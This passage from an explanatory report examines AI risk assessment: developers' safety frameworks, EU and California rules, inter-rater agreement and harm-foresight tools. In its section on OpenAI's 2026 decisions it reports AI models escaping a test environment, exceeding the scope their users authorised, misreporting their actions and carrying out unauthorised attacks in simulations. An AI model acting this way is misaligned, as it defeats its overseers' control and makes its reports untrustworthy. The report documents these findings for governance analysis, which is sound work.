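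Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. The argument might be that the model lacks a dangerous ability, that safeguards would contain it, or that it is unlikely to attempt harm. OpenAI said it was still working towards this goal, and acknowledged that it would be hard to make safety cases as rigorous for AI as they are for aircraft or nuclear plants.

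Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic substantially rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February 2026. The policy, now at version 3.4, includes a roadmap of safety goals and regular Risk Reports, which examine the company's safeguards as well as its models. Anthropic expects to publish these reports every three to six months, and it publishes test results in a system card with each new model. On that schedule, a training run could begin between two reports.

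Anthropic (2026) said the rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy was meant to keep what had worked and make the company's decisions more transparent. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the new version broke promises many people had relied on and that its basic principle is flexibility. Since April 2026, Anthropic has let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to be independent of the company's investors, request an external review of a Risk Report.

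The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework calls for regular tests to give early warning that a model is approaching a threshold. If a model reaches one, the company reviews a safety case before releasing it. For thresholds on advanced AI research, the company also does this before large-scale internal use. Stelling and colleagues found that the framework relies on discretionary wording, such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

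| Developer | Before training | Before staff use | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety documentation before continuing some runs, as a stated aim | Safety review, with tests of alignment and ease of monitoring | Further review and tests, with outside testers for the most capable models |
| Anthropic | A periodic Risk Report, which may come before or after the run starts | A periodic Risk Report, which may come before or after staff use starts | Tests of dangerous capabilities, published in a system card |
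| Google DeepMind | Early-warning tests on existing models | Safety case for large-scale use, if the model reaches an AI research threshold | Safety case, if the model reaches a threshold |

The most definite checks come at release. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a US organisation that evaluates AI models, describes a similar pattern across the industry. It gives three examples of when companies should run tests: before deployment, during training and after deployment.

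### What the EU Code and California's law require

The EU's AI Act sets extra duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes a model has if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers can show that they meet these duties by signing the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which has applied since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

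| Moment | EU Act and Code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Before or during training | Notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass the computing threshold, then complete a framework within four weeks | Have a published framework and follow it |
| During development | Run lighter tests at trigger points the company has chosen, such as an amount of computing or a new group of users | Follow the framework |
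| Before extensive staff use | Run lighter tests, if this is one of the trigger points | Review risks and safeguards as the framework describes; send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use |
| By release | Complete a full risk assessment and report it to the EU's AI Office | Publish a report that summarises the risk assessments |
| After release | Update the assessment and report serious incidents | Report critical safety incidents and review the framework every year |

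A company can estimate how much computing a training run will use before it starts, so regulators can learn about a very large run before there is a model to test. Neither law requires a company to get a regulator's permission to begin training.

SB 53 also covers use inside the company, whether or not the model is released. OpenAI's framework covers internal use only "in some cases", where a model might get around human oversight. It does not cover, for example, a staff member using an unreleased model to plan an attack, although other security rules may.

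California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of the company's own framework, which is less than 1% of what GPT-4 cost to train. Stelling and colleagues add that it is unclear what counts as a violation. A promise to "consider" a pause commits a company to very little, so the law gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague.

The EU Code also deals with who inside the company is responsible. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the four roles that a provider must assign:

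- Risk oversight means supervising the whole process, for example through a board committee.
- Risk ownership means managing the risks of particular models, which might fall to a head of research.
- Support and monitoring means helping the risk owners and checking their work.
- Risk assurance means telling the board whether the process is adequate, as an internal auditor would.

The people in these roles must also have enough staff, money, information and computing power. A safety team can't test a model properly if the product teams are using all the machines. The provider has to describe the roles in its framework, so it should settle them long before a release deadline. The Commission's report adds a checklist for this, but a company could fill every role and still let its chief executive overrule everyone in them.

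### How much do the frameworks commit companies to?

Stelling and colleagues evaluated twelve frameworks in 2025 and found few firm commitments in them. The researchers scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A practice that a framework didn't mention scored 0%, and an exemplary one scored 100%. Firm wording such as "we will" scored higher than tentative wording such as "we may consider".

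Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20% and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also worked out what a company would score if it copied the best practice any company had adopted on each criterion:

| Area | Median | Best company | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
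| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

The gap is widest in governance, where companies could improve a lot by copying one another. More than half had no commitment on internal audit, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero. Analysing risk is harder, and even the companies' best practices combined score only 39%.

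Several of the areas where companies were weakest matter most at the start of a project. No company committed to a process for discovering kinds of risk that it had not already listed. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often using words such as "severe" without a measurable limit. A company that hasn't set this limit before training will have to set it when a finished model is already waiting for approval. Plans for preventing loss of control were mostly descriptions of future research.

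The scores measure what companies wrote down, and practice can be better or worse. xAI, for instance, released Grok 4 without a model card, despite committing to share evaluation results. A company could also score well on thresholds while setting them far too high. The researchers work or worked at SaferAI, which developed the benchmark and helped one of the companies, G42, write its framework. They describe the benchmark as an aspiration, so 34% doesn't mean that Anthropic is doing a third of what is necessary. The evaluation also predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite and OpenAI's staged reviews.

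### OpenAI's decisions in 2026

OpenAI changed its plans several times in 2026 because of safety findings. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported that an unreleased model had escaped its isolated test environment, and that early evidence suggested a model called Astra might reach the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. The company paused reinforcement learning on its latest model for two weeks. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached the threshold, the first of the company's models to do so.

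Putting the large run on hold is the clearest case here of a safety concern changing a project before a major training step. However, the warning came from an incident and from tests of existing models, so this case doesn't show that assessing the planned run would have revealed the problem.

The best-known decision came much later in a project. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but scrapped the release after its researchers raised concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within the scope its user had authorised and whether it accurately reported what it had done. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn’t quite meet the bar" for safety,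 according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

This is good evidence for three of the four outcomes: OpenAI did an assessment, found a risk, and changed its decision. It is weaker evidence that harm fell, because nobody can observe what the model would have done in public use. It also provides little evidence about assessment at the start of a project, since OpenAI had already trained the model and scheduled its release.

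Improving on a predecessor is also a weak standard if the predecessor has problems. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, points out that Britain's AI Security Institute had just reported that GPT-6 Astra, already on the market, carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

November's staged reviews changed OpenAI's procedure rather than stopping one model. If OpenAI follows them, a model with the same faults might fail review before staff use it widely. Outsiders may be able to check some of this. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* reports that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, have begun to examine OpenAI's alignment work, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The programme began only in November, so it is too early to know whether their findings will change any decisions.

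### Should developers test late or decide earlier?

Developers have good reasons to do most of their testing late. Before a model exists, they can't measure how often it deceives its users, and a version tested halfway through training could look dangerous but turn out fine, or the reverse. Staff who use a model also find behaviour that artificial tests miss, and OpenAI uses these findings to decide whether to release it. The company believes that monitoring after release may be a better defence against political influence campaigns than testing beforehand, because much depends on how people use the model.

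Failing a late test doesn't always waste the whole investment. OpenAI lost a release and some of the later training on GPT-6.1 Astra, but it plans to build later versions on the same base model, which is the most general part of the work. This weakens the argument that late changes are ruinously expensive, though reusing the base model would not help if the dangerous ability came from it.

Critics reply that the pressure to approve a model is greatest just before release. OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra a day before its annual developer conference, and Jackson reports that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. A company in a weaker position might have released the model. Several frameworks also measure risk relative to competitors' models, which Stelling and colleagues fear could let standards fall across the industry.

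Jackson mainly objects to a private company making the decision. He wants governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release, but that decision would still come after training. A government that wanted to decide before training would probably have to rely on the model's planned computing power and the results of earlier models. This would delay many harmless training runs and might miss a smaller model with a dangerous skill.

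A developer can avoid much of this difficulty by making its early decision conditional, which doesn't require an accurate forecast of the finished model. Before a run starts, the developer can write down which test results would stop the run, when it will do the tests, which safeguards must already work, and who can halt training without the chief executive's approval. The wording must be firm, and an outsider must have seen the document before the results come in.

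## Why is there no standard method yet?

Organisations can already follow standard processes for assessing AI risk, such as those from ISO and NIST. But they don't have a standard method, meaning one that would lead different competent teams to roughly the same result for the same system and allow fair comparisons between systems.

Suppose two cities are considering the benefits tool from the earlier example, which led to 955 needless checks for 45 frauds, or about 21 per fraud. The first city files these checks under "operational errors", rates them as minor, and tolerates up to 30 per fraud, so it approves the tool. The second files them under "discrimination" because they fall mainly on single parents, rates them as severe, and tolerates only 10 per fraud, so it rejects the tool. Both followed ISO's steps, so an auditor who checked only the process would pass them both.

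For both cities to reach the same answer, a method would need shared risk categories, a shared severity scale and a shared threshold for what is acceptable. It would also need measures that people have good reason to trust, data on how often each harm occurs, and follow-up on whether earlier predictions came true. Research could supply some of this, but part of the disagreement is about values, which more data won't settle.

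### Categories, severity scales and thresholds

The MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database, collects more than 1,700 risks from 74 existing frameworks. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026), from the audit firm Eticas, explains that these frameworks sort risks in different ways. The IBM framework sorts them by stage of the system's life, and a Chinese one by the source of the risk. Another lists 314 types of risk taken from regulations and company policies. A biased fraud score could therefore appear under "training" in one list, "poor data" in another and "unlawful discrimination" in a third.

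Comparing how many risks two assessments found is almost meaningless, because one team may count as a single risk what another counts as four. The repository sorts its entries into seven broad domains, which makes it easier to search, but many of the entries overlap. Eticas has responded by adding another taxonomy to the field. It has 70 subcategories and links to 18 other frameworks, which makes it easier to translate between them.

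Even with shared categories, assessors would have to decide how bad each result is. Eticas shows how it does this using published test results for an older version of GPT-4. The testers gave the model someone's email address and checked whether it would reveal it. The model never did when the prompt contained no example of such a disclosure, but it did so 51% of the time after one example and 84% after three. Eticas rates the severity of these results as 1, 4 and 5 on a scale from 0 to 5. The firm grades by the worst result, so the model gets an E, the lowest grade. The average disclosure rate, 45%, would not have shown how quickly the protection failed as examples were added.

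The cut-off points are a matter of judgement. Eticas starts its top severity band at a leak rate of 60% when the user supplied the personal data, but at 30% when the model reveals data it memorised in training, because the user may not know about the exposure. That distinction is sensible, but another firm could just as reasonably start the top band at 10%. Galdon Clavell and colleagues call their bands a first attempt, and Eticas keeps most of its other cut-offs private, so outsiders can't apply the full method.

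Setting a threshold for acceptable risk is even harder. In some older fields, a regulator sets one. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, for example, treats a yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000 as roughly the most that an industrial activity may impose on a member of the public. Death is easy to define and count, but a benefits tool can cause delay, debt, fear and unfair suspicion, and no agreed scale converts these into one another. Any limit also weighs harm to claimants against savings for taxpayers, so an engineer has no special authority to choose it.

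### Choosing what to measure

Two teams can agree that a tool must be fair and still measure fairness differently. *Measuring the right thing* (Buijsman and Veluwenkamp, 2025) discusses software that decides who gets a loan. An assessor could compare groups by the share of people who get a loan, the share of creditworthy people who are approved, or the share of people who would default but get a loan anyway. Mathematicians have proved that a system can almost never do best on all such measures at once.

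Assessors who report every measure still have to choose between them, and the choice can have serious consequences. In one set of simulations, software that was fair by one measure, because it gave loans to equal shares of each group, lent to many people in the disadvantaged group who could not repay. Their defaults sometimes left that group worse off than if it had received fewer loans.

Buijsman and Veluwenkamp suggest justifying a fairness measure in two steps. The team first decides what fairness should achieve in this setting, then picks the measure that best tracks that aim. Amsterdam's measure, for example, followed from its aim of spreading needless investigations evenly. The two steps make the choice easier to criticise, but another equally careful city could start from a different aim and choose a different measure.

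### Base rates and follow-up

A base rate is how often a harm occurs across similar cases. To calculate one, an assessor needs the number of cases in which the harm occurred and the total number of cases the system handled. Twenty wrongly stopped payments is a rate of 1% if the system handled 2,000 claims, but 0.01% if it handled 200,000. A collection of news reports about AI failures usually gives neither figure reliably.

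*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to quantify AI risks. The participants warned that developers tend to publicise successes rather than failures, and that incident records often lack detail about what the AI did. Even when the damage is clear, investigators may struggle to tell how much of it the AI caused and how much people caused.

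A city could collect better data on its own tool because the city makes thousands of similar decisions. It could record the outcome of every investigation and check a random sample of low-scoring claims. Without that sample, the city would know how often the model wrongly flags people but not how much fraud the model misses.

Follow-up requires predictions that can be proved wrong, and "moderate risk" is too vague for that. If the city predicts between 1 and 10 wrongful stoppages per 1,000 claims and then counts 25, its assessors were too optimistic. One wrong prediction is weak evidence about the method, but a large set of predictions can show a pattern of errors. Of 100 hazards that assessors rate as 10% likely, about 10 should occur. If 40 do, the next project should not rely on the same estimates.

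This check is harder when mitigation succeeds. If assessors predict a harm and the city prevents it, their prediction will look like a false alarm. They could avoid this by recording two estimates, one with the planned safeguards and one without, though only the first will be easy to test.

### Why nuclear and aerospace methods don't transfer directly

Nuclear engineers have estimated the probability of disasters since the 1970s, even though disasters are rare. In a fault tree, they start with an accident, such as damage to a reactor's core, and work backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it. If an accident requires two pumps to fail and each has a 1% chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 0.01%, provided the failures are independent. Engineers can often estimate the chance of each failure from tests and maintenance records.

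This approach assumes that engineers can list most of the ways a system might fail. Jackson and colleagues argue that the assumption does not hold for general-purpose AI, which people use for an open-ended range of tasks. New models can also change the odds within months, and the harm depends on what attackers, defenders and ordinary users do.

The parts of an AI risk are rarely independent. Suppose a cyberattack has four steps, and an attacker using an AI model has a 50% chance of completing each one. If the steps are independent, the whole attack succeeds about 6% of the time. If the same skill decides all four, it could succeed up to 50% of the time. An analyst could estimate the connection between every pair of factors, but the number of pairs grows quickly, from 10 with five factors to 45 with ten. Most current risk models assume the factors are independent.

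The biggest obstacle is that nobody can check the results. An insurer can compare a flood model with decades of flood records, but the AI catastrophes that concerned the workshop have not happened. Analysts therefore have to rely on substitutes such as test scores and expert judgment. Test scores measure whether a model has an ability, but not how often someone will use it to do harm. Few experts know both AI and a field such as biological weapons well. Some researchers ask language models to stand in for experts, which is cheap but relies on AI to estimate the danger of AI.

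The EU's Code of Practice calls for developers of the largest models to use "state of the art" risk modelling but doesn't define the term. Jackson and colleagues compare two candidate methods. In one, analysts split a scenario into steps and estimate how much AI changes the chance of each. The other uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked causes whose probabilities analysts update as evidence arrives. The first gives more detail about a particular attack, while the second is better for deciding whether the overall risk has crossed a limit.

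Workshop participants expected the field to need several models rather than one. Two models might give different estimates of the yearly damage from cyberattacks but rank the same safeguard as the most effective at reducing it, and a government could act on that ranking. Researchers can also test parts of a model. For example, they can give novices a hacking task, let only some of them use AI, and compare the difference in success with the model's assumption.

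The paper mainly recommends institutional changes, including independent evaluators, shared systems for reporting incidents, and legal protection for people who disclose a risk in good faith. Developers would publish their general assumptions but show dangerous details only to trusted bodies. These measures would give analysts more evidence, but none would produce an agreed method by itself.

The workshop covered cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control over AI, but not bias. A benefits tool makes mistakes often enough for them to be counted, so the two cities could estimate the number of needless checks much better than anyone can estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe. They would still disagree about how many needless checks to tolerate.

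### How far do assessors agree?

Inter-rater agreement is how far independent assessors give the same case the same score, beyond what chance would produce. A common measure of it is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Researchers calculate chance agreement from how often each assessor uses each score. If two assessors give nearly everything a 2, they will agree most of the time even if they never look at the evidence.

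In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026), two assessors scored 15 security controls in each of two open-source AI projects. They scored each control from 0 to 3 and could use only listed files as evidence. They gave the same score in 18 of 30 cases, or 60%, compared with the 32% expected by chance. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.41.

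Eleven of the twelve disagreements were by a single level. Plain kappa treats these as badly as a disagreement between 0 and 3, so researchers often use weighted versions that penalise small differences less:

| Penalty for a disagreement | Kappa for the same 30 pairs of scores |
|---|---|
| The same for every disagreement | 0.41 |
| Grows with the distance between the scores | 0.58 |
| Grows with the square of the distance | 0.73 |

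By a common convention, the first two values count as "moderate" agreement and the last as "substantial". *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of AI governance measures, shows how much kappa can vary in a small sample. Two raters scored seven items, and their kappa was 0.53 or 0.74 depending on the weighting. Agreement on one more item would have raised the higher figure to 0.87. A kappa is therefore hard to interpret unless the weighting, the raw agreement and the number of cases are reported with it.

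A larger test found better agreement between raters. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) studied security threats to a Google protocol that lets AI shopping agents make payments. One rater had already placed each threat in a severity band. Eight others then assessed 15 threats each, and their answers led to the same band as the first rater's in 111 of 120 ratings (92.5%). Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that can handle many raters, was 0.80, with a plausible range of 0.52 to 0.98, so the true level of agreement could be fairly modest.

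The raters in this test answered 21 narrow questions about each threat, and the researchers calculated the severity band from the answers. Two raters could differ on several answers and still produce the same band. The researchers also told the raters which version of the payment system to consider.

Raters tend to agree much less when they make open judgements of harm to people. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI replies to messages about mental health. Although they had detailed descriptions for every score and 90 minutes of joint training, alpha for the severity of potential harm was about zero. They disagreed most about some of the gravest subjects, including suicide. In an experiment with Farsight, a tool that helps developers imagine what could go wrong, raters also agreed poorly about harms.

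Interviews suggested that the psychiatrists had understood the instructions but held different views of good care. One looked first for direct harm, while another wanted the AI to state plainly that it was not a professional. In 96% of the cases where the first psychiatrist gave a reply 4 out of 5 for making its limits clear, the second gave it 2. Averaging those scores would produce a 3, which neither psychiatrist thought was right. Their ratings of the severity and likelihood of harm also rose and fell almost together, which weakens the case for treating the two as separate axes of a risk matrix.

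The subject alone does not explain the disagreement. In *Beyond the Flag* (2026), three psychiatrists used a written scale to rate the suicide risk in 20 online posts and agreed closely, with weighted kappas between 0.94 and 0.96. The sample was small, and matching a post to a described level is a narrower task than judging how a reply might affect an unknown person. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) found a similar pattern among AI models used as judges, whose agreement was fair to good where the rubric pointed to specific wording, such as a drug dose, and low where the rating required clinical judgement.

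Narrow technical rubrics have an advantage because assessors look at the same evidence and answer small, concrete questions. Even so, the two security assessors disagreed, mainly where a document described a practice but no file proved that the project followed it. A city could ask concrete questions in the same way, such as whether a letter to claimants gives a deadline and a phone number, rather than whether it is "respectful".

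But assessors can agree and still misjudge the risk. For example, they could all confirm that the letter has a phone number but miss that nobody answers the phone. A method's designers can also raise its kappa by dropping the questions that are hardest to answer, and these may concern the worst harms.

### Europe's late standards

The EU's AI Act relies on technical standards to turn its general duties into detailed requirements. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write these standards at the European Commission's request. The Commission then checks each one against the Act before listing it in the EU's Official Journal, according to its *General FAQ*. If a provider follows a listed standard, regulators assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity").

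The Commission made its request in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025, a timeline from the Council of the EU shows. The standards bodies missed that deadline, and the Commission moved it to August 2026, when the rules for high-risk systems were then due to start. In October 2025 the standards bodies asked a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to have the standards ready by the end of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The delay was one reason lawmakers later postponed the rules themselves.

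The first standard for high-risk systems, EN 18286, came out in July 2026. It gained legal effect on 14 October, after the Commission listed it, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. It covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises, controls and documents its work. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as one of the first in a larger set of standards that will also cover risk management, cybersecurity and logging.

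Much of that set is unfinished. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* page lists January 2027 as the publication date for the cybersecurity standard. According to Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, the European AI committee has published 18 documents and has 35 in development. The published ones include background reports and a standard on the skills of AI ethicists, so the count is a poor measure of how much of the Act they cover.

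EN 18286 therefore adds another standard process. The risk management standard could come closer to a method, but it would have to set scales and limits for products as different as exam software and medical devices. If it leaves those choices to providers, as ISO did, two providers could both comply and still reach results that nobody can compare.

### Should everyone use the same method?

Some researchers doubt that a single method is desirable. *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* (Watkins et al., 2021) examines impact assessment in several fields and concludes that it need not take the same form everywhere. People have to decide what counts as an impact, when to assess it, whose interests matter and who does the assessing. Those decisions determine who has to answer to whom. If officials or companies fix the decisions in a template too soon, the people affected may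 lose the chance to argue for different ones.

The way Europe makes its standards gives some support to this worry. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to be more open about how the standards bodies develop AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). A committee that decides which harms are "severe" makes a political choice, even if its members see it as technical work. Tailored assessments can also find things that a general form would miss.

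But letting every organisation design its own assessment causes problems. A regulator with 500 reports can't tell which ten to inspect first, and a city can't compare the risks of two suppliers' tools. Researchers can't learn which methods predict harm if every team records different things. An organisation that wants a reassuring result can also pick the categories and thresholds that produce one.

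Regulators could reduce the conflict by standardising what cities report and leaving more of the judgement open. Every city might have to report how many people its tool affects, the tool's error rates for each group under stated definitions, numerical ranges for the harms the city predicts, and what happened a year later. It would also have to publish the limit it set and who chose it. Each city could still hold its own workshops with claimants and add harms that the form leaves out.

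Watkins and colleagues might reply that even a short form leads teams to focus on whatever is easiest to count, and that busy teams may do nothing beyond it. Regulators would need to revise the form as people discovered new harms, which would make older records harder to compare with newer ones. The two cities could still reach opposite decisions about the benefits tool, but their residents could see that one city accepts 30 needless checks for every fraud and the other only 10.

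## Can people foresee an AI system's harms at the start?

An early assessment is useful only if the assessors can think of serious harms before there is a system to test. In experiments, a good aid helps people list more possible harms, but researchers rarely check whether those harms later occur. The break-even calculation for the benefits tool assumed that an early assessment catches 40% of serious flaws, and none of these experiments provides a measured figure to replace that assumption.

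### The Farsight experiment

The most careful test is in *Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024), which studied Google staff who write prompts, the instructions that tell a language model what to do. In the first part of the study, which interviewed ten of them, three of the four with expertise in responsible AI usually thought about harms while writing a prompt, but none of the six without it did.

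The researchers then built Farsight, which works inside the program where people write prompts. It shows news reports about similar AI systems that went wrong. A language model also suggests who might use the planned feature, who else it might affect and how it could harm them. The prompt writers can edit these suggestions in a branching diagram. A simpler version, Farsight Lite, has no diagram. For comparison, the researchers combined two existing guides into one document, with questions from Microsoft and a list of 20 kinds of harm.

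The main experiment had 42 participants and three steps:

1. Each person spent up to 10 minutes listing possible harms from a feature that shortens emails, with no help.
2. Each person spent up to 25 minutes doing the same for a feature that detects toxic text, using one of the three aids. The researchers assigned the aids at random, within the limits of people's schedules.
3. Each person spent up to 10 minutes listing harms from a feature that summarises articles, again with no help.

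The first and third features are similar, so the change between them shows what people had learned from the aid:

| Aid in step 2 | People | Average change in harms listed without help |
|---|---|---|
| Farsight | 14 | +2.42 |
| Farsight Lite | 14 | +3.00 |
| Existing guides | 14 | −0.14 |

Practice alone probably does not explain the gains, because the group with the existing guides had the same practice and did not improve. Three people in that group listed fewer harms the second time, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the long document had tired them. The statistical tests compared each group's change with zero, not with the other groups' changes. They therefore show that people improved after using either version of Farsight, but are weaker evidence of how much better Farsight is than a guide.

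Of the 42 participants, 28 also did a fourth task with a different aid. People listed about four more harms with either version of Farsight than with the guides. But a language model had written many of those harms and people only had to select the ones they agreed with, which makes the result less impressive.

Seven raters, four of whom had worked on the paper, scored the 989 harms for likelihood and severity without knowing which aid had produced them. Neither average score changed significantly after participants used any of the aids. But the raters barely agreed. Their kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance, was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. For example, one participant had written that a wrong summary might damage a journalist's reputation. On a scale from 1 to 4, three raters scored the likelihood of this harm as 1, 4 and 3, and its severity as 1, 3 and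 4.

Wang and colleagues conclude that people found more harms while the quality stayed the same. However, the ratings were so noisy that the quality could have risen or fallen without anyone noticing.

### What a longer list is worth

A longer list does show that people searched more widely. Before using an aid, most participants started with technical failures, such as a wrong summary. Afterwards, more of them started by considering who would use the feature and for what. Those who had used the full version of Farsight were especially likely to consider people who don't use the product themselves, and harms that lead to further harms. For the benefits tool, someone who would otherwise have written "missing records" could instead picture a single parent who has to explain a missing record to an investigator.

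To find out whether people had foreseen anything, researchers would have to wait and then calculate two figures:

coverage = serious harms that occurred and were on the list ÷ all serious harms that occurred

precision = listed harms that occurred ÷ all listed harms

Suppose a system goes on to cause five serious harms. A team without an aid lists seven possible harms, and three of them occur. With an aid the team lists ten, three more than before:

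| List | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Seven harms, three of which occur | 60% | 43% |
| Ten harms, three of which occur | 60% | 30% |
| Ten harms, four of which occur | 80% | 40% |

The second and third lists are equally long, so the Farsight experiment could not show a difference between them. The second only gives the team more to read than the first, while the third is clearly better than the first if the extra harm is grave.

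Longer lists of harms also have drawbacks. Some participants found the suggested harms far-fetched, and others felt anxious because the tool did not say what to do about them. One warned that a long list could use up people's limited "empathy quota". A team with ten possible harms and time to deal with three has to choose, and the raters' scores suggest that colleagues would choose different ones.

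The experiment ended minutes after people had used the aids, and the researchers supplied all the features as examples. One participant said the harms would make them reconsider whether a feature was worth developing, but it wasn't their feature, so there was no decision to follow up.

### Newer tools, and the one study with a follow-up

Most developers don't volunteer for experiments about harm, and those who do may be unusually willing to think about it. In *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* ("RAI" stands for responsible AI), Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to reach the developers who don't volunteer. They began by observing meetings at a technology company, where data scientists largely ignored the risk templates. One team filled them in afterwards, but only to show clients that it had complied.

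The researchers advertised their experiment as a study of how people evaluate machine learning, without stressing ethics, and screened out applicants with a strong interest in responsible AI. The 29 participants assessed their own projects. Everyone did the first task without help. For the second, the researchers randomly gave each person either two ordinary stories about possible harms or two "sticky" ones. A language model wrote both kinds, but the sticky stories had to be concrete, severe and surprising. In one, a maintenance system keeps postponing repairs to the accessibility lift because hardly anyone uses it, until the lift traps the disabled employee who depends on it.

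| Second task | Time on first task | Time on second task | New kinds of harm found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stories | 7.5 minutes | 8.3 minutes | 0.31 |
| Sticky stories | 5.4 minutes | 16.6 minutes | 1.38 |

One participant, who worked on code generation, dismissed the subject and listed no harms in the first task. After reading the sticky stories, he accepted that his model could work worse for code written by people who don't use English, which is a specific, believable flaw in a real project.

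The researchers chose the sticky stories for severity and surprise, not likelihood, and a check found 89% of them relevant to the system in question, compared with 98% of the ordinary ones. A team that remembers a story like the one about the man in the lift may pay less attention to a dull error that happens every day.

Two months later, Nahar and colleagues asked 25 of the participants whether they had changed anything. Nine replied. The six who had read sticky stories described changes such as recruiting more varied people for data collection, checking training data more strictly and rewriting a product's terms and conditions. The three who had read ordinary stories reported vague plans or no changes. Of these studies, only this one asked about later design decisions in real projects. But nobody checked the answers, and participants who had changed something had more reason to reply.

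Other studies measured changes within a single session. In *Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit to Support Reflective Juxtaposition of Values* (2026), Sinlapanuntakul, Moon and colleagues gave 12 professional designers an invented brief and a set of cards that placed values next to possible harms. One designer had sketched an AI that detects a student's stress and suggests a break. A card about autonomy made her see that she was taking the choice away from the student, and she restructured the whole idea.

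Designers who saw a harm card in the first ten minutes changed the core of their concept 3.26 times on average, compared with 1.84 times for the others. This is weak evidence that earlier is better, because the researchers did not randomly assign who saw the cards early, and designers who saw them late had less time left to change anything. Whole-number counts from groups this small also cannot average 3.26 or 1.84, so the researchers either weighted the counts or made a mistake.

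*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) presents a tool that compares a planned product with 2,034 recorded incidents and shows the most relevant ones. In a test of the tool, 21 students and researchers drew a plan for assessing a product's risks, used the tool, and then revised the plan. They rated their revised plans higher on all 11 questions, including clarity and completeness. The study had no control group, so an extra hour of thought might have raised the ratings as much. Participants also knew which plan was supposed to be better.

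Two tools are designed to fit into the way companies plan products. In the experiment for *AI LEGO* (2025), a developer drafts a plan for an AI system, and then a product manager and a designer separately look for choices in it that could cause harm. This is closer to a real review than one person making a list, but the projects were invented, so nobody went on to build them. *Privy* (2025) helps teams foresee privacy risks in a product idea. Its developers interviewed 11 AI and privacy practitioners and asked, among other things, whether a past discussion about a product might have gone differently with the tool, which the practitioners could only guess.

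Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2024) note in *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template with AI Practitioners* that developers of such templates rarely publish evaluations, so there is little evidence that the templates work. In their own study, 13 practitioners and compliance experts found a report based on the new template more complete than one in the usual format. The participants judged whether the report contained the necessary information, not whether its predictions were right.

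| Study | What it compared | What it measured | Later design decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Three aids, assigned at random | Number and ratings of harms | No |
| Nahar and colleagues | Two kinds of story, assigned at random | Time, kinds of harm, signs of reflection | Yes, as reported by nine people |
| Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues | Early and late use of harm cards, not at random | Changes to a concept | Only within the session |
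| Tang and colleagues | Plans before and after using the tool | People's ratings of their own plans | No |
| Bogucka and colleagues | Two report formats | Completeness and usability | No |

### The premortem and its 30%

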